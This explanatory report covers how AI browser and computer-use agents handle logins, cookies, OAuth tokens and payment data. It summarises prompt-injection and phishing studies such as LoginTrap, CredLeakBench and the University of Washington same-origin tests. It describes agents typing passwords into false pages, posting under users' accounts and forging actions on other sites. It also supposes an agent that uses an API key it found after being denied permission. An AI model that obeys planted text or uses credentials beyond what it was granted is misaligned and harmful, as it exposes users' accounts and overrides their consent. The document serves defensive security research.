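# How AI browser and computer-use agents capture credentials and accounts: logins, cookies, OAuth tokens and payment pages

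## How browser and computer-use agents come to hold credentials

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. A computer-use agent operates a whole computer, through the screen, a command line or both. Someone might ask a browser agent to find last month's electricity bill, or a computer-use agent to match a folder of invoices against an accounting program. The agent needs a credential to finish either job. A credential is anything that proves the right to use an account, such as a password, a one-time code, a session cookie, a token, a key or a card number.

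AI browser and computer-use products are recent and change quickly, but the credentials that agents encounter have changed much less. According to *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), Anthropic released its first computer-use tools in October 2024, Perplexity announced its AI browser Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Less than a year later, OpenAI was retiring Atlas, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users until 9 August 2026 to save their bookmarks.

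Credential capture means that a party obtains a credential, or an agent uses one, without the owner's permission. Account capture means that someone else gains control of an account, or an agent acts in it beyond what the owner allowed. Account capture can happen without anyone seeing a password, because of how agents work and how websites recognise their users.

### The agent's loop, and what reaches the model

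The model cannot operate a browser directly, so a program around it does the clicking and typing. The model outputs a request for an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model outputs a response with no further requests. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* calls this cycle the "agent loop". OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same cycle in five steps, with a new screenshot after each round.

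For the electricity bill, the program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the browser. The model replies with an instruction to click the sign-in button. The program clicks it, takes another screenshot and sends that back. The model can also request several actions in one reply, which can complete a multistep operation in a single turn. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to approve important steps to check before each action.

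Everything the program sends back, including screenshots, enters the model's context, which is the text and images the model uses to pick its next action. Many agents also read the page's structure, though rarely its raw code. Labels, buttons and form fields reach the model through the accessibility tree, a condensed outline of the page that browsers keep for screen readers. In an example from Vardanyan, a form with one box for a weight took more than 100 lines of code but only a couple of lines in the accessibility tree. A computer-use agent may also receive the contents of files and the output of commands.

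Some secrets reach the agent by routes that a user would not think of. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, current in October 2026, warns developers that a browser's network and console records often contain tokens, and that download addresses often contain credentials. It recommends removing them before the model receives the text. The tools that read those records are off by default. So is a tool that runs the model's own code inside a page, because such code has the page's full privileges, including access to cookies. Anthropic advises enabling it only in sessions that hold no credentials. Page text and screenshots are also sent to Anthropic as part of the request and fall under its data-retention rules, so a password that appears in either could leak from there too.

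Developers sometimes give the model credentials on purpose. Anthropic says a developer can put the username and password in the prompt if the model needs to log in, but warns that logged-in applications raise the risk of a bad outcome. This guidance is in tension with an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, which listed keeping account logins away from the model among its precautions.

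### One sign-in and one OAuth grant

Suppose the user signs in to the electricity company's site by hand. The browser loads the sign-in page, the user types a name and password, and the browser sends both over an encrypted connection. A well-run site keeps only a scrambled version of the password. It scrambles the password it receives in the same way and compares the two. If they match, the site asks for a one-time code, a short number that comes by text or email or from an app on the user's phone. The user then types in the code.

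The site now opens a session. It generates a long random value, records which account the value belongs to, and sends it to the browser, which stores it as a session cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request to that site, and the site treats the request as the user's. The cookie replaces the password and code for anywhere from an hour to months, depending on the site.

OAuth lets one application act in a user's account at another company without receiving the password. For example, a scheduling tool may need to read someone's calendar. The tool sends the user's browser to the calendar provider with a list of the permissions it is requesting, called scopes. The provider has the user sign in, unless a session is already open, and shows a consent screen that names the tool and its scopes. If the user agrees, the provider sends the browser back to the tool with a short-lived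 code. The tool's server exchanges the code for an access token and sends the token with every later request.

The tool often also receives a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so a grant approved in seconds may last for years. The grant's scopes determine what the tool can do. A token for reading a calendar can't be used to send mail, but a single click on the same consent screen can approve access to a whole mailbox. An agent working in a signed-in browser can also open that screen and click the approval button itself.

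A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the user's device or in a password manager, and the site holds only the public key. At sign-in, the user unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses it to sign a challenge from the site. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends to a service to show which account it belongs to. Programs use API keys unattended, so services usually don't require a second check.

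### Why a stolen cookie or token works without the password

An ordinary session cookie works for whoever presents it, because the site checks the password and two-factor code before issuing the cookie and does not check them again. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* explains that cookie theft bypasses two-factor authentication because it happens after login, and that stolen cookies keep working even after the user has found and removed the malware that took them. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) notes that malware on a machine can read the files and memory where browsers keep their cookies. Most OAuth access tokens also work for whoever presents them, but only within the scopes they were granted.

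Google's remedy is to tie the session to the device. Chrome creates a key pair on the device and protects it in a security chip, and a site can then request proof that the user is still on that device (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the feature's general availability on Windows in April 2026. *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (Google, 2026) reports that on 28 May Google turned it on by default for users of its Workspace office suite in Chrome on Windows.

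A copied cookie should be much less useful under this scheme. But the scheme should offer no protection against an agent that goes wrong inside the browser where the user signed in, because that agent's requests come from the right device with the right key.

| Credential | Where it sits | Can an agent see it, or only use it? | What its loss allows | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The user's memory or a password manager; the site keeps a scrambled version | Sees it if it is in the prompt or readable in a form; only uses it if other software fills it in out of the model's sight | Sign-in from anywhere, unless the site wants a second proof; also sign-in wherever the user has reused it | Change it, and end open sessions separately if the site does not |
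| One-time code | A phone app, text message or mailbox, usually for minutes | Sees it if it can read the mailbox or messages, or if the user pastes it into the chat | One sign-in or one account recovery, usually in combination with something else | It expires; requesting a new one often cancels it |
| Passkey | Private key on a device or in a password manager | Does not normally see it; can start a sign-in that the user then approves | Little to copy; the danger is someone controlling the unlocked device or the password manager | Delete it in the site's account settings |
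| Session cookie | The browser's profile on disk and in memory | Uses it on every page it loads; may see it if it can run code or read the profile's files | Acting as the user until the session ends, with no password or code | Sign out of all sessions |
| OAuth token | The connected application's servers, or a file on the computer | Usually only uses it through a tool; sees it if it turns up in a log, address or file | Whatever the scopes permit, for as long as the grant lasts | Remove the application in the settings of the account that granted access |
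| API key | A settings file, an environment variable or a secrets store | Sees it if it can read files or run commands there | Whatever the key permits, often including running up charges | Delete the key at the service and issue another |
| Card number | The browser's autofill, a shop account or a digital wallet | Sees it when typing it or reading a filled form; only uses it where the shop has the card on file | Purchases, until the bank or the card's limit stops them | Have the bank block and replace the card |

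The difference between seeing a credential and using it matters most for session cookies. Many sites mark their cookies so that scripts in the page cannot read them, but the browser still attaches them to each request. An agent can therefore keep acting as the logged-in user without the cookie's value ever entering its context.

### Indirect prompt injection and the same-origin policy

The model reads the user's request and the page's content together and does not always keep them apart. Indirect prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It is indirect because the attacker leaves the text where the agent is likely to find it and never addresses the agent directly. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ben-Gurion University, assumes an attacker with very little access, who can post a comment or review or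 buy an advertisement but cannot run code on the victim's machine, hijack a session or watch the model's reasoning.

AI companies do not claim to have solved this problem. Anthropic writes that Claude sometimes follows instructions in a page even when they conflict with the user's. It has trained the model to resist such instructions and runs classifiers over what the browser returns, but still tells developers to keep the model away from sensitive data. OpenAI rightly asks developers to treat only direct instructions from the user as permission, but a model may still break this rule.

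Browsers have long defended against hostile pages with the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port, in practice roughly one site. Without the policy, a recipe site in one tab could read the bank balance in another.

An agent can get around the same-origin policy by reading a figure on a bank page, keeping it in its context, and typing it into a form on a recipe site. No script crosses between origins, and to the browser this looks like a person reading in one tab and typing in another. Vardanyan, summarising analyses by security vendors, describes AI browsers as bypassing the policy through cross-site actions on the user's behalf. He has a stake in this conclusion because he runs a browser-agent company and argues for narrow tools with limits written in code. But Shapira and colleagues,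 who are outside the industry, also point out that the browser trusts the agent as it would trust the user.

### Three places an agent can run

If injected text can steer an agent, the damage depends on what the agent can reach at that moment. *Mind the Web*, by Shapira and colleagues, sorts agents by this access. Extension-based agents work in the browser the user already has open. Local clean-browser agents start a fresh browser on the user's machine. Remote isolated agents run in a sandboxed browser elsewhere, and a "semi-stateful" variant keeps logins between sessions.

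**The user's own signed-in browser** exposes the most. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that works with the accounts the user is already signed in to and has permission to read page text, click, type, take screenshots and switch between tabs. *Codex Chrome extension* recommends OpenAI's equivalent for sites such as Gmail, Salesforce and internal company tools. An agent in this position can reach every live session and any password or card number that the browser fills in automatically. An open mailbox is probably the most serious exposure, because it receives one-time codes and the password-reset links for most other accounts. An AI browser such as Comet belongs in the same class once its owner uses it for everyday sign-ins.

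**A clean local browser** starts without any of the user's credentials. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes one inside the ChatGPT desktop app, alongside control of desktop programs and of the user's regular Chrome. Anthropic added one to Claude Cowork, its desktop tool for delegated work, in August 2026. But Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* says that anything the user signs in to there remains available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* listed autofill, password management and extensions among the features, and these account for most of an ordinary browser's value to attackers.

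Claude Cowork can also import cookies from the user's main browser, but Anthropic's pages conflict on which sites are included by default. The announcement, *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, says the import leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chooses them. The help article says every site on the list starts selected, with those sites labelled and placed at the top. The default determines whether a user who clicks straight through gives Cowork access to their email.

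An agent that uses a clean browser on the user's machine may also be able to access local files. Browser Use, the open-source agent of this kind that Shapira and colleagues tested, had access to them by default.

**A remote browser with its own cookies** keeps the agent away from the user's local files and everyday sessions. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a separate computer that uses none of the personal browser's tabs, saved passwords, cookies or sign-ins. The user logs in through a form that hides the password from the model, but the agent can still use the resulting session, which persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. This browser is semi-stateful in the terms of *Mind the Web*, as was Operator, the earlier OpenAI agent in that study.

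Shapira and colleagues list nine types of attack and mark which kinds of agent each could affect. All nine apply to extension-based agents, eight to clean local browsers, seven to remote browsers that keep logins, and four to remote browsers that keep nothing. Those four attacks abort the task, trap the agent in a loop, send it to another site or corrupt its answer, and none needs a credential to be present. The counts reflect what the researchers judged possible, not how often attacks succeeded. The largest drop, from seven to four, comes when remote browsers don't keep logins, and moving the browser off the user's machine seems to matter less.

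### Three routes to harm

**The agent discloses a secret.** Shapira and colleagues built a travel website, planted instructions in its comment section, and asked agents to do ordinary jobs such as summarising the page. Do Browser, an extension-based agent, went to a Facebook login form, uncovered the password that the browser had filled in for a test account, and sent it to the researchers' server. The dots in a password field hide the text from onlookers, but not from software that controls the page. The researchers demonstrated this attack but reported no separate success rate for it.

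An agent can also disclose a secret more directly, by typing it into the wrong form. OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it. This is sound advice, because scripts on a page can read a field before anyone submits the form. The remedy for disclosure is to keep the secret where the model cannot read it.

**The agent acts wrongly inside a live session.** On the same site, planted text led Do Browser to use a Twitter test account to post a confession of theft. Operator submitted an embarrassing comment under the name of a logged-in user who had asked it to handle the task end to end while they were away. Without that instruction, the researchers found it much harder to get Operator to post without asking for confirmation. Neither case exposed a credential, so hiding the password from the model would not have prevented the posts, and changing it afterwards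 would not have removed them. An agent in a live session can also start a password reset or redirect the recovery message, and the user can then lose the account.

Shapira and colleagues measured success rates for some attacks by running Browser Use on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials for each pairing of attack and model. Attacks that stole files or posted on social media succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of trials. These figures are good evidence that such attacks could work in 2025. They are poor evidence of how often the attacks would succeed now, because newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the researchers sometimes reworded an instruction that had failed.

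**The agent finds and uses a credential that nobody gave it.** This can happen without an attacker. Suppose an agent with a command line is repairing a website, is denied permission for a step, and finds an API key in a settings file that would let it proceed. Using the key may look like the helpful next step, and the service will accept it. How much an agent can find depends on what is stored where it can read. In one *Mind the Web* demonstration, Browser Use was supposed to summarise a web page but instead opened a system file on the user's machine and sent off its contents. That file maps computer names to network addresses and is not normally secret, but API keys are often stored in files that are just as easy to read.

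OpenAI instructs agents to use only the sensitive values that a user has provided or explicitly authorised. It also advises developers to start the agent's browser without any environment variables, which are named settings that a program inherits from the computer and in which developers often store keys. This precaution is more dependable than the instruction because it still works when the model does not follow the instruction.

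## Passwords typed into false login pages: the LoginTrap experiment

Phishing usually means tricking a person into typing their password into a copy of a login page. When a browser agent does the typing, the attacker has to mislead the agent instead. In August 2026, researchers at Tongji University in Shanghai published LoginTrap, an attack they used to test whether a web page can make an agent log in when its task doesn't require it.

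The attacker in this experiment controls the text on a page the agent visits and a false login page reachable from it. The attacker does not know what the user asked for, which model the agent runs on or how the agent works. The planted text presents signing in as an ordinary step towards whatever the agent is already doing. This is indirect prompt injection, but the attacker never tells the agent to drop the user's task, so a model trained to ignore commands that contradict the user has fewer signs of an attack to detect.

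### The design and its three measures

The researchers copied 80 live web pages and served them from a local test environment. They took 1,175 tasks from Mind2Web, an established collection of web tasks for testing agents. The tasks were everyday requests to look something up, compare options or find a detail on a page. Travel sites were the largest group, with 24 pages and 309 tasks, and the rest covered services, information, shopping and entertainment.

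An automated process fitted the planted text to each page and screened it with GPT-4o before the trials, so the results apply only to text that passed this screening. Each run began in a fresh copy of Chrome and lasted at most five steps. The task background included invented personal data that the agent could type into a form. The researchers scored the actions recorded in the browser, not the agent's own account of them.

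The LoginTrap researchers defined three measures. The login entry rate is the share of tasks in which the agent clicks through to the false login page. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which it also types sensitive data into the form. The page exploitability rate is the share of pages on which the attack succeeds at least once in nine attempts. For each page, the researchers picked three tasks at random and ran each one three times.

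### Why agents that finished more also leaked more

The first test ran Browser Use, the open-source agent from the *Mind the Web* study, on GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents opened the false login page in 93 per cent of tasks and typed sensitive data into it in 86 per cent, so they filled in the form more than nine in ten times that they opened the page. Each of the 80 pages succeeded at least once in nine attempts with every model.

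The second test kept GPT-4o as the model and varied the agent program that ran it. In Browser Use, the model picks each browser action directly. LiteWebAgent, an academic system, has the model describe an action, then finds the matching page element in a separate step. Skyvern divides the work among a planner, an actor and a validator that checks progress. Across the three, the entry rate (opening the login page) ranged from 84 to 94 per cent, while the success rate (completing the form) varied more, from 68 to 89 per cent.

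Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most consistent in filling in the false login page after opening it, and they usually leaked data on the first attempt. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 also opened the page very often, but they sometimes left the form half-finished, stopped early or went back to the original task, which protected the data by accident. LiteWebAgent's extra step can protect data in the same way, because it gives the agent more chances to select the wrong element or miss a field. Skyvern's validator may even help the attacker, because it counts filling in the form as progress once the login is part of the plan.

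The researchers inferred this explanation from the action logs and the agents' designs, but did not test it by varying reliability alone. It is still plausible, and it suggests that developers shouldn't expect more capable agents to become safer on false login pages without a separate check on logins.

### Nine attempts on one page are not independent

All nine attempts failed on a small number of pages under LiteWebAgent, and on some under Skyvern. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 68 per cent of the time, the lowest rate among the three architectures, the chance of all nine failing on a page would be 0.32⁹, or about 0.004 per cent. That is roughly one page in 28,000, and the experiment had 80 pages.

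Attempts on the same page therefore can't be independent, since they share the page, the planted text and, in groups of three, the task. The attack also works better on some pages than others. If it succeeded only 20 per cent of the time on one page, nine attempts in a row would fail about 13 per cent of the time. An average of 68 per cent can include a few such pages and many others on which the attack almost always works. The researchers suggest that a login prompt fits more naturally on shopping, travel and entertainment sites, where accounts and bookings are normal.

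By the same arithmetic, the 100 per cent page exploitability in the four-model test is less informative than it looks. With an average success rate of 86 per cent, nearly every page should be exploited at least once in nine attempts. The number of attempts before the first success is a better measure of the differences between models.

A real attacker could also learn from failures. The Hacker News (2026) describes work by the security company Guardio in which a scam page is revised repeatedly, based on what the agent flags as suspicious, until the agent enters a victim's credentials. The finished page should then work on other users of the same agent. Such an attacker cares less about how often a first attempt succeeds than about whether any version of the page works reliably.

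### Defences and limits of the experiment

The researchers tested defences in the task instruction, in the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and in a check on actions before the agent carries them out. All three reduced leakage, but none eliminated it. The researchers recommend that future defences check whether the user's task needs a login, as well as whether the page looks suspicious.

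*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) tests a similar defence. Its social-engineering attacks on web agents succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time on average. A module that compares the page with the user's goal before an unsafe action cut success rates by up to 78.1 per cent on average and increased running time by 7.7 per cent. The module looks worthwhile, but it would still let some attacks through.

LoginTrap tested conditions that favoured the attacker. The secrets were already in the model's context, so the agent could type them without using a password manager or getting approval. An agent that had never received a password would have had nothing to type into the same page. Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a form on a mock website asked for an email address, and the agent submitted its email address, password, API key and GitHub access token. This demonstration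 is weak evidence about mainstream products because Okta sells identity software and used an uncensored model.

The pages in LoginTrap were also local copies, so the agents did not see the addresses they would see in a real attack. Stronger models have since replaced all four that the researchers tested.

### Newer models on false login pages

In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Central Florida tested newer models. They invented 15 services, from banks to health providers, gave the agents made-up account details, and paired each phishing case with a genuine one. In one setting, the user supplied an address and asked the agent to sign in. In the other, the agent sorted an inbox without being asked to sign in. The researchers counted a leak only when the agent submitted account data, and also counted how often it failed to submit a form on the genuine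 site.

The table shows, for four of the seven models, the percentage of phishing cases in which each one leaked. The first four columns cover the setting where the user asked the model to sign in.

| Model | No guidance | General safety advice | Instruction to compare addresses | Address-checking tool | Inbox only, no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9 | 53.6 | 12.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
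| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2 | 23.4 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1 | 59.4 | 25.0 | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3 | 75.5 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 43.8 |

General advice to act safely barely helped, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with it. Telling agents to compare the page's address with the official one helped much more. Agents told to do this also completed more genuine sign-ins, except for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which already completed nearly all of them.

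The first column probably overstates the danger for a famous bank, because the services were fictional and agents without guidance had no official address to compare against. In one type of case, the false address differed from the real one only in its ending, so an agent could hardly know which was right.

Much of the remaining leakage came from cases where the address was correct but the connection was unencrypted, so anyone able to intercept it could read the password. When the user asked for a sign-in, Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6 per cent of these cases and Sonnet 5 in 87.5 per cent, averaged over all the guidance conditions. Excluding these cases, Opus 4.8's overall leak rate falls from 31 to about 23 per cent, and Sonnet 5's from 20 to about 10. They made up 12.5 per cent of the phishing set, almost exactly the share that both Claude models still leaked with an address check. The models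 seem to have compared the name of the site and ignored the connection.

The low leak rates in the inbox setting can be misleading, because Opus 4.8 leaked nothing there without guidance but left 94 per cent of the genuine requests undone. Caution also reduced genuine sign-ins when the user asked for one. Compared with a neutral request, a request to check the address first cut Sonnet 5's leak rate from 32.8 to 7.8 per cent, but raised the share of genuine sign-ins it failed to complete from 1 to 51.6 per cent. Urgent wording, which is commonly used to deceive people, had mixed effects. When the user asked for a sign-in, all four models leaked less often under pressure than with a neutral request. In the inbox setting, pressure raised Opus 4.8's leak rate from 0 to 6.2 per cent and GPT-5.6-luna's from 25 to 34.4 per cent.

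Ahmed and colleagues also tested agents on phishing messages about a real task, with the genuine address available in the account records or an older email. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached the real site without leaking anything in 27.7 per cent of cases, while Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never reached the real site.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, report far lower rates. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave ordinary tasks on them to agents running six recent models, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5. Credential phishing deceived the agents in 7 per cent of episodes. When the user's instruction contained a password, code or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it.

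GPT-5.6 Luna, which was tested in both studies, fell for credential phishing in 6 per cent of *ScamWorld* episodes but leaked credentials in 83 per cent of the unguided sign-in cases in *CredLeakBench*. Every scam site in *ScamWorld* was designed to show a visible sign of fraud before the final step. In most *CredLeakBench* cases, the only sign was the address, which the user had supplied. The most likely explanation is that recent models notice suspicious content much better than suspicious addresses. In *ScamWorld*, only 3.2 per cent of the replies that flagged a scam cited the address alone, and hiding the address from the agents made little difference.

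### Recognising a false page and stopping at it

Models often recognise phishing when asked to look for it. Jason Meller of the password-manager company 1Password claims in Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* that all the leading models can do this. Yet when his company gave models an inbox, a password vault and a routine work task, they fetched stored passwords and typed them into a false login page. 1Password sells a product that addresses this problem, but *ScamWorld* found a similar gap. Its agents identified 97 per cent of the scam sites when asked directly, and stopped with a warning in 75 per cent of episodes when given a task. Wu and colleagues caution that the two tests used different instructions, so an agent that proceeded may not have recognised the fraud at the time.

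A short reminder can close part of this gap. *ScamWorld* added one sentence telling the agent that some sites might be scams and that it should check before paying or sharing details. In tests on three models, this reduced deception by 24 percentage points across all kinds of fraud, and completed tasks on genuine sites by 3 points. The general advice in *CredLeakBench* may have had less effect because it didn't mention the danger or when to check.

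An agent can also lead the user to a phishing page. In 2025, Guardio sent a fake bank email to an inbox that Perplexity's Comet was handling. Comet marked the message as a task from the bank, opened its link to a live phishing page and prompted the user to enter their credentials. The page had been online for several days, but Google Safe Browsing, the warning list that Chrome uses, had not flagged it. Wu and colleagues cite a measurement in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took an average of 4.5 days to do so. When an agent opens a login page, the user may assume that it has checked the address.

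### Passwords and passkeys tied to an address

A password manager stores each password with its site's address and offers to fill it in only on a login page whose address matches. A convincing logo or a plausible reason to sign in doesn't affect this check. Infantino, Ali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vault Raider* that browser autofill can easily stop phishing for this reason. Autofill would also have stopped LoginTrap if the password had been in the manager and the model had no access to it.

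Passkeys offer more protection, partly because the agent has no secret to type. The device stores each private key with the site's domain, and at sign-in the browser reports which site is asking, so the device finds no matching key on a false site. The device's signature also covers the site's address, so an attacker can't use a signature from a false page to sign in to the real site. Browsers allow passkeys only over secure connections, so they also protect against the unencrypted cases that the Claude models missed.

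This protection works only if the software makes the comparison, and an agent can often get around it. If the model can read the vault, it can copy a password and type it anywhere, as the models did in 1Password's test. A password in the prompt is just as exposed. A credential broker avoids this by signing in on the agent's behalf.

Password managers can also be attacked when they fill logins in desktop applications, where they have no website address to check, as Infantino and colleagues demonstrated. This matters for computer-use agents, which work in desktop applications as well as in the browser.

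One-time codes, like passwords, aren't tied to a site's address. Datadog Security Labs documented a phishing operation against Amazon's cloud console that collected codes from email, text messages and authenticator apps. The false site submitted each code to the real one before it expired and took over the resulting session. Many sites that accept passkeys still allow a password and code as a fallback, and an attacker can steer an agent to that option.

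Checking the address also doesn't protect the user when the address is genuine, as it was in the Facebook demonstration from *Mind the Web*. If the user is already signed in, an attacker may not need a login page.

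## Signed-in sessions and cookies: the University of Washington test of seven browsers

An agent in a signed-in browser may be able to carry data between sites that the same-origin policy keeps apart. The separation then depends on how well the agent resists planted instructions.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026: Brave's Leo, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Google's Gemini in Chrome, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested Atlas both as an ordinary chat assistant and in agent mode, where it could click and type.

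### How the researchers found out what an agent had read

The researchers put test pages on two domains, each with a different fact about an invented person called Alice. They wrote on one page that Alice likes cats. That page contained a frame, a window that shows another page, and on the framed page they wrote that she likes horses. Sites use frames for adverts, maps and payment forms. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

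The researchers counted a single success as a "yes" and retried failed attempts at least three times in new chats. They also chose permissive settings that let Claude act without asking first and let Atlas use the tester's cookies in agent mode.

A "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes", because the researchers recorded what an agent did and often couldn't tell whether it could do more. In Firefox the limit is clearly part of the design. When the user clicks a button to summarise the page, the chatbot receives the text of the outer page with no trace of any frame. Atlas in its ordinary mode sometimes read frames in early trials and then stopped, which suggests that only the model's training or instructions prevented it from doing so. A more skilled attacker might get past such a limit.

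Microsoft partly funded the work through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the safer products in the test. The researchers have published their test pages, so others can check the results.

### What each agent read and did

Every product could read pages as they appear to the signed-in user, although Atlas in agent mode could do so only in its logged-in setting. The table shows the results most relevant to moving data between sites. For the last column, the researchers told the agent to do whatever the page instructed, so this was a weak test of whether instructions planted in a page can steer an agent.

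| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Reads text typed in an ordinary field | Reads a masked password | Types when the user asks | Follows the test page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | With permission | With permission |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
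| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Atlas in agent mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could read a frame from another site and type into a page, which lets an agent take data from one site and enter it in another. Copilot read other tabs without asking, but it couldn't type, so an attacker would have needed another way to get the data out.

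Atlas in agent mode and Claude also read a word the researchers had typed into a masked password field. Claude's explanation was that it had read the page's underlying structure, but a model's account of its own methods isn't reliable. A password manager therefore gives less protection, because an agent on the genuine page could read the password after the manager fills it in and repeat it elsewhere. The researchers did not demonstrate such a theft.

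Claude was the only agent that ran its own JavaScript in pages, including in frames from other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome because of this ability in their public Q&A, updated in April 2026. The Q&A advises users to be careful with all such products, while the paper recommends avoiding them.

### How an agent carries data between sites

Suppose a hostile page contains a frame that shows a page from the user's bank. The hostile page's scripts can't read the frame, but when the user asks the agent to summarise what is on the screen, the agent reads both pages together. Planted text then leads the agent to type its summary, including data from the bank's page, into a form on the hostile page, and the form automatically submits it to the attacker.

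This version of the attack works only if the bank allows other sites to show its pages in a frame and its cookies still work there. The frame stays empty if the bank forbids framing, and it shows a signed-out page with nothing worth stealing if the browser doesn't send the bank's cookies. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge that, for these reasons, frames from other sites generally contain no secrets on the modern web.

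The attack also works in the other direction, with a hostile frame inside a sensitive page. Neither setting blocks this version, because the user has opened the sensitive page directly and signed in. The University of Washington's news report compares it to an advert on an email site that takes information from the user's emails. A bank that shows no outside content would be safe from this version, but many other sites earn money from adverts.

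### One completed demonstration and three products at risk

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft only on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, where it worked in both directions between the outer page and the frame. They used a simple planted instruction and their own test pages, and took no real person's data.

Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions, because each could read across sites and type. The researchers didn't find planted text that worked on any of them, but they didn't try sophisticated versions. Anthropic blocks Claude from some sensitive sites, including banks.

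The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt-injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. The paper says Perplexity did not reply either, but the university's news report says that Perplexity declined. The researchers' public page lists Firefox both as declining and as not replying, and leaves Perplexity out, so the "Firefox" listed as declining is probably a mistake for Perplexity.

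OpenAI's objection has some merit, because a simplified attack on test pages doesn't show how often a real one would succeed. But the researchers were reporting a missing barrier between sites, and training a model to resist planted text reduces the need for that barrier without restoring it.

The product used in the demonstration is no longer available. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its browsing features into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI gives no security reason for the change in its notice, but it warns users who export their Atlas cookies or session files to share them only if they trust the recipient and understand what access the files may give. The ChatGPT desktop app and Chrome extension that replaced Atlas need separate tests because they may handle frames and tabs differently.

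### Forged actions and mixed-up memories

An agent that can type can also act on another site. In cross-site request forgery, one site makes the browser send a request, with the user's cookie, to another site where the user is signed in. Sites often defend against this by putting a random value, which other sites can't read, in each genuine form. This defence should fail against an agent that opens the genuine form and fills it in, because the agent submits the random value with the rest of the form.

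Roesner and Kohlbrenner judged that forged actions were possible on Atlas, Gemini, Claude and Comet if the agent followed planted text. In their harmless test, instructions in a frame led Claude to change some words on the outer page. This was not a complete attack, because Claude asked for confirmation and the tester gave it. In 2025, planted text got Do Browser to post on Twitter, which was a complete forged action on another site. Researchers at the Black Hat conference in 2026 went further and took over accounts, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

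An agent's memory can also mix information from different sites. Comet correctly listed animals that Alice liked, using pages the tester had visited earlier. A hostile page could have added a false animal to that list without instructing the agent to do anything. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest a more serious case, in which the agent recognises a fake bank page but remembers its phone number and later gives it to the user as the bank's. They did not test this, but it seems realistic because Atlas had mixed up the contents of different tabs when asked to remember them.

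### How often agents leak data across sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates, which the Washington test did not. In June, the researchers tested Comet, Atlas and three open-source agents. They built imitation websites, including banks, mailboxes and pharmacies, and filled them with invented private data. In each run, the user first asked the agent to do a task on one of these sites, then gave it an ordinary task on an imitation of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where the researchers had planted text asking for the private data. They counted a leak only when the agent wrote exactly the data that the planted text requested.

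The researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each combination of sites only three times. Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, but all the combinations together give 150 runs for each model. The published results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas. Comet leaked the data in roughly 60 to 67 per cent of runs, depending on whether it used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

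In these tests the planted text worked from start to finish, which answers much of OpenAI's objection. The results for Comet also go further than the University of Washington test, which found only the preconditions for an attack, although the data came from the agent's history, not from a frame. Wang and colleagues did not test Gemini in Chrome or Claude for Chrome.

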